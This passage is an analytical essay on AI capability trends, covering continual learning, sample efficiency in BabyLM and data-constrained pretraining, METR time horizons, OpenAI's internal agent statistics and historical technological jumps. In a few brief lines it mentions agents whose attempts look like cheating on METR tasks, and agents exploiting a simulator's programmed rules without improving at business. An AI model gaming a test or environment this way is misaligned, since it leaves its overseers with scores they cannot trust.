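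They could instead train one model on everybody's records. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel relays the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might do jobs and bring what they learn back to a central "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. This avoids averaging weights, but whoever trains the central model has to filter 200,000 records a day, protect old skills during training and get permission to use the data from companies that may not want their work to benefit their competitors' AI.

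### Whether the gap would close suddenly

Patel predicted in June 2025 that solving continual learning would cause "a huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models. But he expected people to see a broken version long before one that learned like a human, because competition pushes laboratories to release features early. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

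By December he was describing a slower process, similar to the development of in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers were still improving five years later. He expected laboratories to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought that reaching human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also expected other companies to work out how the first version worked by using it, and soon copy it.

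In *AI 2027*, continual learning develops from periodic retraining. Developers update their models every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work, until AI-assisted research finds a better method. A co-author, replying to Patel in 2025, gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to speed up the research itself, so that the field would go through the same steps but make several years of ordinary progress in one.

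A simple calculation shows how poor memory could improve without an obvious jump. Suppose an agent gains one unit of skill each working day but loses a fixed share, f, of what it has already gained. After n days, it has:

skill = (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ) ÷ f

| Share lost each day | After 10 days | After 100 days | After 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 95 | 632 |

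An agent that learns one unit a day and forgets 10% of what it knows each day stops improving after a few weeks. A new method that cut forgetting to 0.1% a day would be an enormous advance, but after ten days an agent using it would have about 10 units instead of 6.5. The difference would take months to become obvious.

Pooling could remove that delay. In one day, ten thousand copies do as many days of work as a single agent does in 27 years. If the copies could combine what they learned with little loss, a better method might produce a sudden gain within days of release. A sudden gain therefore requires low forgetting, reliable merging and enough variety in the work for the copies to keep learning, all at the same time. If these advances arrive separately, the gains should be spread over several years.

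Competition might still make the later stages fast. In December 2025, Patel thought that diminishing returns and imitation by rivals would keep the first successful company from pulling far ahead. In his 2026 predictions, he gives more weight to a feedback loop in which the best model attracts more users, learns more from their work, and gets further ahead. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it publicly until June. If models learned mainly from use, Mythos would have missed a great deal of experience in those four months, so companies would be under pressure to release even an imperfect learner early.

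## Learning from few examples

A model that kept everything it learned after release could still learn slowly, because each example might teach it very little. One of the calculations about pooled copies assumed, for illustration, that a model needs 1,000 times as much data as a person. The actual ratio depends on what the model is learning and at which stage of training.

### Three kinds of example

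Sample efficiency (improvement per example or trial) means something different at each stage of training. In a model's first stage of training, the examples are pieces of text. Researchers usually measure progress by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A method that reaches the same loss with half as much text is twice as sample-efficient.

In reinforcement learning, one example is a whole attempt at a task. If the checker only reports success or failure, an attempt provides at most one bit of information, and much less when the result is easy to predict. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the average is:

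information per attempt = −(0.01 × log₂ 0.01 + 0.99 × log₂ 0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

An attempt can run to thousands of tokens, and in initial training the model would have received feedback on its prediction of each one. Getting less feedback per attempt hardly matters for coding tasks, because a computer can run thousands of attempts overnight, but it matters a lot when each attempt takes a week in a laboratory.

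A model can also learn from examples in its prompt. Frontier models are often good at this and can copy an unfamiliar format after seeing it two or three times.

Being good at one kind of learning doesn't make a model good at the others. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train language models on no more text than a growing child hears. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers hoped to test the entries by prompting them, but found that in-context learning doesn't develop reliably from so little text. Earlier research found that the mechanism behind it appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So frontier models seem to learn quickly from a prompt because they first learned slowly from an enormous amount of text.

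### Children and language models

Children hear an estimated two to seven million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). That makes 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, which the researchers rounded up to 100 million when designing the first BabyLM contest. They estimate that language models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

Some models now use far more than that. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that developers who want a small, cheap model may train it on 2,000 tokens for every parameter (another name for a weight). For a model with eight billion parameters:

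- 8 billion × 2,000 = 16 trillion tokens
- at about 0.75 words per token, 12 trillion words
- 12 trillion ÷ 100 million = 120,000 times a child's total

A child who heard seven million words a year would need 1.7 million years to get through that much.

This ratio is partly a commercial choice. Under the 2022 Chinchilla rule, the best model for a fixed amount of training compute is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. An eight-billion-parameter model would need 160 billion tokens, or 1,200 times what a child hears. Developers use a hundred times that much because extra text improves a small model without making it more expensive to run. The larger ratio therefore measures how much text developers use, which may be much more than a model needs for any particular skill.

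The ratio is also misleading because models learn far more subjects than any child does, including tax law, Python and forty languages. The BabyLM contest allows a narrower comparison because it tests small models on skills that children have. On a grammar test called BLiMP, a model has to prefer the correct sentence in a nearly identical pair. Warstadt and colleagues report that the 2023 contest's overall winner scored 85% after training on 100 million words, while Llama 2, a large Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, scored 84%. The best entry scored only about three points below people.

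For English grammar, then, the gap in data has almost closed. Other skills are further behind. On a set of reading and reasoning tasks, the small models came close to Llama 2 only after extra training on examples of each task, while Llama 2 was just given a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues also point to a 2025 test of the unspoken rules of conversation, such as giving as much information as the listener needs. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse on it than children.

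Children also see, touch and move, so a count of words leaves out most of what they learn from. But adding pictures hasn't helped small language models much so far, as it should if this were the main reason for the gap. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the contest's image-and-text track beat the organisers' own baselines. This is weak evidence about children, because a captioned photograph of a cup teaches less than picking one up, only one image-and-text model entered in 2025, and the way the organisers supplied the images may have held entrants back.

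Another objection is that evolution did much of a child's training in advance. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. Sixteen trillion tokens take up tens of millions of megabytes. Evolution can't have stored nearly that much knowledge in the genome, but it could have stored a very good way of learning. If it did, that would explain the gap but not remove it, because language models would still lack that better way of learning.

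People may also do much more processing per word. A rough estimate of all the computing a human brain does in a lifetime is 3 × 10²³ operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the eight-billion-parameter model takes:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but the two totals are still surprisingly close given that the amounts of text differ by a factor of 120,000. Gul and colleagues also think BabyLM models are unlikely to use more computation than a child does. This suggests that a model might need less text if it used more compute on each piece.

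### What BabyLM entrants have tried

The first contest attracted 162 models from 31 teams. The most successful used an improved version of the transformer. Many teams tried showing the model easy text before hard text, but this mostly made no difference. The best aggregate score rose only from 66% with ten million words of training text to 74% with 100 million.

In 2024, the winning team trained one model both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Entries that used more compute that year tended to score higher, often because they went through the text many more times. Children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, so from 2025 the organisers limited entrants to about ten passes through the text.

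Progress on 100 million words then stalled. The organisers retrained the 2024 winner under the new limit, and its best version scored 63.0 on language tasks, against 58.4 for the best new entry. On ten million words, the best new entry was ahead by one point. But only four teams took part in the 100-million-word track, so the stall may be due more to a lack of effort than to any limit on what small models can learn.

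Reinforcement learning has had mixed results at this scale. One team had a larger model score its small model's stories and won the interactive learning track, with 54.4 on language tasks against a baseline of 54.1. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small model that was poor at grammar both before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning. Its best version scored 56% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50% and the baseline scored 72%. It did get better at tracking objects as they moved between boxes. These results are weak evidence about large models, which start reinforcement learning with far more knowledge.

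The largest recent gain came from changing the training text. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes an entry that ranked first in the new multilingual track when submitted, 11 points above the baseline. Its developers summarised the English text, translated it into Dutch and Chinese, and packed it more efficiently into the model's training examples. However, the tools used for the summaries and translations were presumably trained on much more text than any child hears, so some of their knowledge may have reached the small model indirectly.

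### Buying data with compute

Kim and colleagues noted that developers use about four times as much compute for pretraining each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%. They therefore limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited compute.

They began by repeating the data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and that useful gains continue until about 16 passes and end at 40. After too many passes, a model overfits, meaning it memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. A larger model didn't solve this, and the loss was higher with 1.4 billion parameters than with 600 million. The lowest loss from this standard approach was 3.75.

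Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, made larger models useful again. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Training keeps restoring the weights that reflect common patterns, while those that reflect a single odd sentence fade away. They found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual setting of 0.1. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also reports that a weight decay of 1.0 cut overfitting by about 70%.

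The old setting, which Kim and colleagues trace to the 2020 recipe for GPT-3, is a good example of neglect in a crowded field. Language modelling had thousands of researchers and billions of dollars, but while new text was plentiful, few people had a reason to find out what worked best when it was scarce.

The researchers next trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different text order, and averaged their predictions. Each model tends to pick up somewhat different patterns, so the average uses more of what is in the text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With more and larger models, the estimated limit fell to 3.17.

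Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of them, but distillation avoids most of the extra compute. The ensemble generates a large amount of new text, and a new model trains on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. A single 300-million-parameter model trained this way kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distilling one model into a new model of the same size also lowered the loss, even though the first model had been trained only on the original text.

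A drop in loss from 3.75 to 3.17 may not sound like much, but loss falls very slowly as data increases. In the fitted curves, the part of the loss above a floor of about 1.92 shrinks in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.235. So:

- standard approach: 3.75 − 1.92 = 1.83 above the floor
- large ensembles: 3.17 − 1.92 = 1.25 above the floor
- equivalent increase in data = (1.83 ÷ 1.25)^(1 ÷ 0.235) ≈ 5.1

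Kim and colleagues' own estimate is that ensembling is worth 5.17 times as much data, but this is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained was worth 3.75 times as much data, and it used far more compute than is standard for so small a dataset. Under the Chinchilla rule, 200 million tokens would be used to train one model of ten million parameters in a single pass. The ensemble's five models of 1.4 billion parameters have 700 times as many parameters in total. If each makes 16 passes over the data, as the researchers' rule of thumb implies, the ensemble takes 11,200 times as much compute.

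Qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) has since reported a larger, tenfold gain. According to the company, an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each performed as well with 100 million tokens of training data as a standard model would with a billion.

### How much of the gap that closes

Each method multiplies the value of the data, so it makes sense to measure progress on a logarithmic scale. Reaching 120,000 takes a little more than five factors of ten, so a tenfold gain covers about a fifth of the distance.

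| Method | Gain in data efficiency | Share of the 120,000-fold gap, on a log scale | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, stronger regularisation (estimated limit) | 2.3 times | 7% | 52,000 times |
| Kim and colleagues, regularisation and ensembles (estimated limit) | 5.2 times | 14% | 23,000 times |
| Qlabs, ensemble | 10 times | 20% | 12,000 times |

The gains in different rows overlap, so they can't be multiplied together. If the fair comparison is with the Chinchilla ratio of 1,200, a tenfold gain closes about a third of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. By either comparison, the known methods have brought useful improvements, but nothing close to a human learner has appeared suddenly.

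The gains may also shrink in larger training runs. Kim and colleagues predict that their gains would stay about the same, but they tested only 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that extra compute on the same data becomes less effective as models grow and as the number of tokens per parameter rises. Its largest model had 600 million parameters, so both predictions about frontier models rest on small experiments.

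### Fields with little data

These methods could matter more to lagging fields than to the frontier. Two hundred million tokens, or about 1,500 long books, might be all the good text a specialist field has. Few such fields would need to train a model from scratch, since they can adapt a foundation model that already covers the language and much of the background.

Kim and colleagues tried this with mathematics. They continued training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on four billion tokens of mathematical text, using smaller batches, repeated passes and an ensemble of eight. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24% to 41%. Training in the original way on the full 73 billion tokens gave 39%, so the researchers claim a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of that gain came from better settings, since smaller batches alone raised the average from 31% to 34% and the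 run on 73 billion tokens didn't use them.

Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle in a small field. The ensemble of five models needed 11,200 times the Chinchilla amount of compute, but 200 million tokens is so little text that the final training runs would cost only about $100 at recent rental prices. Finding the right settings would cost more. Some gaps that come from scarce data are therefore partly due to a lack of effort, and somebody who knows the new training recipes could close them fairly quickly.

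Most of this evidence concerns text. A biology laboratory or a robotics company may have few records because each trial is slow and expensive, so how much a model learns from each trial matters more. EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play, which shows that large gains of this kind are possible in simple simulated worlds. We can't tell from the gains from ensembles of language models how large such gains could be with real towels or cell cultures.

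Current general models serve these fields worst because their methods depend on plentiful examples, so one improvement in sample efficiency could help many of them. How many would benefit at once depends on how far short of data each one is. Suppose the fields have between 1/100,000 of the data they need and all of it, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold gain in efficiency would then give another fifth of them enough data. But if most had about a thirtieth of what they need, nearly all would have enough once the gain passed thirtyfold. Nobody has measured how these shortfalls are spread.

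### When a slow learner becomes useful

Even steady technical progress could look abrupt to the people who use AI. Suppose a new employee needs to see a task ten times before doing it well. An AI system that learned 100 times more slowly would need 1,000 demonstrations, and few managers would give that many. Cutting the number to 500 would make the system twice as good at learning, but the manager still wouldn't use it. A manager willing to give 20 demonstrations would have no use for the system until it learned half as fast as a person, and would then find it worth using.

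Different jobs would reach that point at different times. If the system starts out 100 times slower than a person and the handicap halves every year, the dates are:

| Demonstrations available | Largest handicap that still works | Years until the system is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 times | 0 |
| 200 | 20 times | 2.3 |
| 50 | 5 times | 4.3 |
| 20 | 2 times | 5.6 |

A chain with thousands of similar shops could easily collect 1,000 demonstrations and train one model for all of them. So for common tasks, a model may be useful long before it can learn from as few examples as a person. The same is true of tasks a model can pick up from a few examples in its prompt or already knows from its initial training. The argument is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words and belong to one workplace, such as recognising cells on slides that a laboratory prepares in its own way. Few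 people there would give more than a few dozen demonstrations, so many of these jobs could become practical within a year or two of each other, once models can learn from that few.

Faster technical progress would bring the dates closer together. The table covers a fiftyfold range in the number of demonstrations. Crossing that range takes 5.6 years if the handicap halves every year, but only 1.7 years if it shrinks tenfold every year. The number of jobs that AI could learn this way might then rise very quickly, even though sample efficiency would still follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

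## Carrying out long tasks without help

An AI system has many chances to go wrong in a job that takes weeks, and its developers have few examples of such jobs to train it on. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that AI agents (models run in a harness that lets them take repeated steps towards a goal) often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single action. Nearly every field has long jobs, so if current general methods can't handle them, almost all fields share a method gap.

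### How errors add up

Suppose a job is a chain of steps, one mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right with probability p. Its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ, so the number of steps it has even odds of finishing is:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

- 99% reliability per step: 69 steps
- 99.9%: 693 steps
- 99.99%: 6,931 steps

If an agent's success rate on each step rose from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps would barely change, but it could do jobs ten times as long. Steady progress in reliability therefore produces exponential growth in the length of the jobs an agent can do. If the error rate halves every four months, that length doubles every four months.

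People make mistakes all the time and still finish long projects, because they notice most of the mistakes and fix them. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, its failure rate per step falls to (1 − p) × (1 − r). At 99% reliability:

| Share of errors repaired | Failures per 1,000 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 69 |
| 50% | 5 | 138 |
| 90% | 1 | 693 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 6,931 |

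Catching nine errors in ten helps an agent as much as making a tenth as many. An agent that went from catching half of its errors to catching 99% could do jobs 50 times as long, so better checking could make long tasks practical quite suddenly. But checking can also introduce errors. If the agent in the third row breaks one correct step in 500 while trying to improve it, the task length it has an even chance of completing drops from 693 steps to about 230. An agent also can't undo some errors after catching them, such as an email it has already sent.

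This formula leaves out other problems with long tasks. An agent's goal can drift as it gets further from its original instructions. If each summary of its work has a 97% chance of keeping a particular constraint, the constraint has only a 54% chance of surviving 20 summaries. Feedback may also come too late. A shop manager who sets a bad price in March may not find out until May, after making dozens of other decisions that could explain the poor sales.

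Training on long tasks also takes a lot of compute. Suppose an agent works four times as fast as a person, so a 40-hour task takes it ten hours, in which it could instead attempt 40 one-hour tasks. If it succeeds at half of the short tasks but only 1% of the long ones, each short attempt provides one bit of information and each long attempt provides 0.08 bits. The long task therefore provides about 500 times less information for the same running time. Developers can reward progress along the way, but someone must decide what counts as progress, which is hard in work such as research, where a promising start often produces no result.

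### From minutes to hours

METR's time-horizon series is the best-known record of how AI has improved at long tasks. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent makes six separate attempts at every task, and reviewers check attempts that look like cheating. A long task has to be one piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system can be one long task when each fix exposes another problem.

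| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months. The first four values come from an enlarged set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with 17-fold for one that doubles every 89 days.

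In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its success curves, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. The change matters little to the trend, since a horizon that doubles every 89 days would regain the lost amount in less than a month.

The larger problem is that METR ran out of hard tasks. To estimate the 50% point, it needs tasks that a model fails about half of the time, and it warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound. METR also had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 when it last updated its list of missing models.

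The time-horizon scale is uneven even below 16 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the two-to-30-minute range somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the early growth in time horizons makes the models' improvement look bigger than it was.

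The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times are off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about five to 28 hours. One bias could still affect the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, the times recorded for those tasks are shorter than the people who did the easier tasks would have needed, and the true growth was faster.

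METR has since extended the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models in November. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

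### Does every minute carry the same risk?

The chain of steps has a simple equivalent for time horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, and its 50% horizon, h, is its half-life:

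success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would finish 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord found that this pattern fitted METR's early data reasonably well. If a task has length t and an agent has a 50% horizon of h, success is 80% when t ÷ h = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32. Every agent's 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, which is easy to check.

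On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum post, lists METR's figures for GPT-5, which allow the same test. The row for Opus 4.6 uses the newer tasks and METR's figures from before the March correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
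| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 minutes | 280 minutes | 63 minutes |

The prediction is too high each time, by a factor of 1.8 for GPT-5 and more than four for Opus 4.6. Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk of failure falls as a task continues, so agents do worse than his first model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

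An agent might become safer during a job because it has understood the problem and the remaining steps are routine. But the same pattern can appear when no agent gets any safer. Suppose half of the tasks suit a model, which has a half-life of eight hours on them, and half don't, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Its average success rate after t hours is:

success = 0.5 × 0.5^(t ÷ 8) + 0.5 × 0.5^(t ÷ 0.5)

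This gives a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, compared with the 29 minutes a constant failure rate would predict. At eight hours the model still succeeds 25% of the time, ten times as often as it would with a constant failure rate, because it has failed nearly all the tasks it is unsuited to early on and those still going are mostly ones it is good at.

METR's detailed results for GPT-5 support this second explanation, because whether the model could finish a two-hour task depended mostly on which task it was. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at one task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. GPT-5's attempts did so on about two-thirds of the tasks.

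If a model reliably finishes some two-hour jobs and reliably fails others, it can evidently sustain two hours' worth of work. It may fail the others because it lacks a particular skill, a tool or enough practice with that kind of problem, rather than a single ability that all long tasks require. Developers can often supply what is missing without inventing a new general method.

### Research work inside AI companies

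METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. METR compares agents with people who have about as much background as a new hire, while much real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs a fixed check.

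OpenAI's records of its own research provide a messier test. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam, a technology writer who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, reports that OpenAI's agents finished only 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without human help. He estimates that their 80% horizon, the length of task they can finish 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes from January to July 2026. He thinks it stayed roughly flat, because July's results were close to the average for the whole period. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting the ECI into time horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed about four hours on METR's tasks, 16 times as long.

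According to OpenAI's November figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Naam was not persuaded by these figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

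Both can be right. METR's logistic formula gives a rough estimate of the two horizons from OpenAI's figures, if one treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
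| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. Extending a curve from such low success rates up to 80% is risky, and the close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he had adjusted his figure upwards. But METR's own tasks showed the same pattern between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, when the 50% horizon rose from 137 minutes to 289 while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27. On those tasks, the pause in the 80% horizon was brief, and Naam's September article puts it at about three hours for Mythos Preview.

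The OpenAI figures also show that multiplying success rates on short tasks gives a misleading estimate of success on long ones. An agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a constant failure rate would finish less than 1% of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of tasks in that range. Their failures on one short task in five or six therefore can't come from a risk that recurs throughout every long task.

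The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. That range is much wider than the gap between the 46% and 35% success rates for the two job lengths, though jobs of different kinds may also differ in length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents' work can look finished while containing mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. Given the arithmetic of repair, this would be the most worrying weakness.

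Naam's flat line also has a weakness, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. Suppose that in January 80% of the tasks are routine and 20% are hard, and the agents complete 90% of the routine ones and 30% of the hard ones. Their overall success rate is 78%. By July they complete 95% of routine tasks and 45% of hard ones, but researchers now trust them with more, and 40% of the tasks are hard. The overall rate falls to 75%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

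Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a two-hour job can be routine or hard. The effect could be hiding real progress in the 80% horizon, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. Google has published figures for only one period, which isn't enough to show a trend.

People also measure the length of the two kinds of task differently. An expert who knows a project well may finish one of METR's tasks much faster than the people METR hires, up to ten times faster according to Naam. A sixteenfold difference between the benchmark and OpenAI's work could therefore come mostly from how people estimated the hours. That would explain why OpenAI's horizon is shorter, but not why it grew so slowly.

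### Shops, cafes and judgment

The hardest long tasks involve running something for weeks or months with nobody to say whether each decision was right. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes several attempts to test this. Vending-machine simulators put an AI agent in charge of a small business. In the AI Village, a group of agents organises live events. In a real cafe and a real shop, AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. 80,000 Hours regards these odd experiments as the best available measures of how well AI handles messy work.

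Trials in which AI agents run businesses test things that METR's older tasks mostly leave out, such as delayed feedback and people who don't do what the agent expects. But a cafe that runs for three months yields only one result. Distinguishing an AI manager that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, with ordinary statistical confidence, would take about 90 cafes for each. A simulator can run that many businesses overnight, but its customers follow programmed rules, and an agent may learn to exploit those rules without getting better at business.

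For its November tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job its own staff do. Those staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both jobs require recognising good work when no program can check the answer, and an agent that can't do that will have trouble correcting its own work in a long project.

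Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in MIT Technology Review's report (via Newsroom America), welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but thought much more work was needed to understand them. A score of zero useful designs also can't show whether the model improved on an earlier one, which may have been far worse or just as bad.

### A steep trend with a slow part

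Current methods have quickly increased the length of the tasks that models can complete alone, for work that a program can check. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview are both transformers with post-training, and developers went from tasks of minutes to tasks of many hours by improving that approach. Releases have stayed close to the trend. Opus 4.6 had 2.25 times the time horizon of Opus 4.5, which is about 104 days of progress at the post-2024 rate. It came out between two and three months after Opus 4.5, so it was about a month ahead of the trend, or somewhat more if the March correction also lowered the figure for Opus 4.5.

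Reliability on ordinary requests and judgment about open-ended work are improving much less clearly. A missing method is a more plausible explanation here. Reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, and longer training on the same kinds of task might not help much. But a shortage of data could also explain the weaker progress, since few people have collected many expert judgments about which research plans or evaluation designs are good. If models trained on such judgments began to produce useful designs, that would show that existing methods could close the gap.

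People still supply most of that judgment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and found human researchers in control, with AI mainly assisting them. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon. An assistant with a short 80% horizon can be very useful because a person reads the result and decides what to do next. Over two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, according to the iXBT article, so the time people spend checking the agents' work is becoming a more important limit.

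## Whether a new general method would arrive as a jump

If current methods can't provide lasting memory, faster learning or good judgment on long projects, someone will have to invent a method that can. We can't infer from the exhaustion claim how suddenly that invention would improve AI, but the history of other technologies gives a starting estimate.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of past progress and five worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events were worth more than ten years, but in trends too irregular for the result to mean much. Jumps are probably rarer in ordinary technologies than these counts suggest, because AI Impacts was searching for jumps and didn't pick its trends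 at random.

Some of the ten had little to do with better techniques. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought that was a good idea. The ship ran at a loss for years. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. The army wanted to frighten a distant city, so it accepted poor accuracy and a small payload. Such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it.

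An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Because of this threshold, the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean had to jump when a missile first had the range. AI Impacts notes that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this.

Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors are closer to a new general AI method, because both came out of new science. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. With superconductors, a weak version came first, but it gave only about a year's warning. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at up to about 30 kelvin, which was surprising in theory but close to the existing trend. A related material passed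 90 kelvin the next year, and the record was around 125 by 1988.

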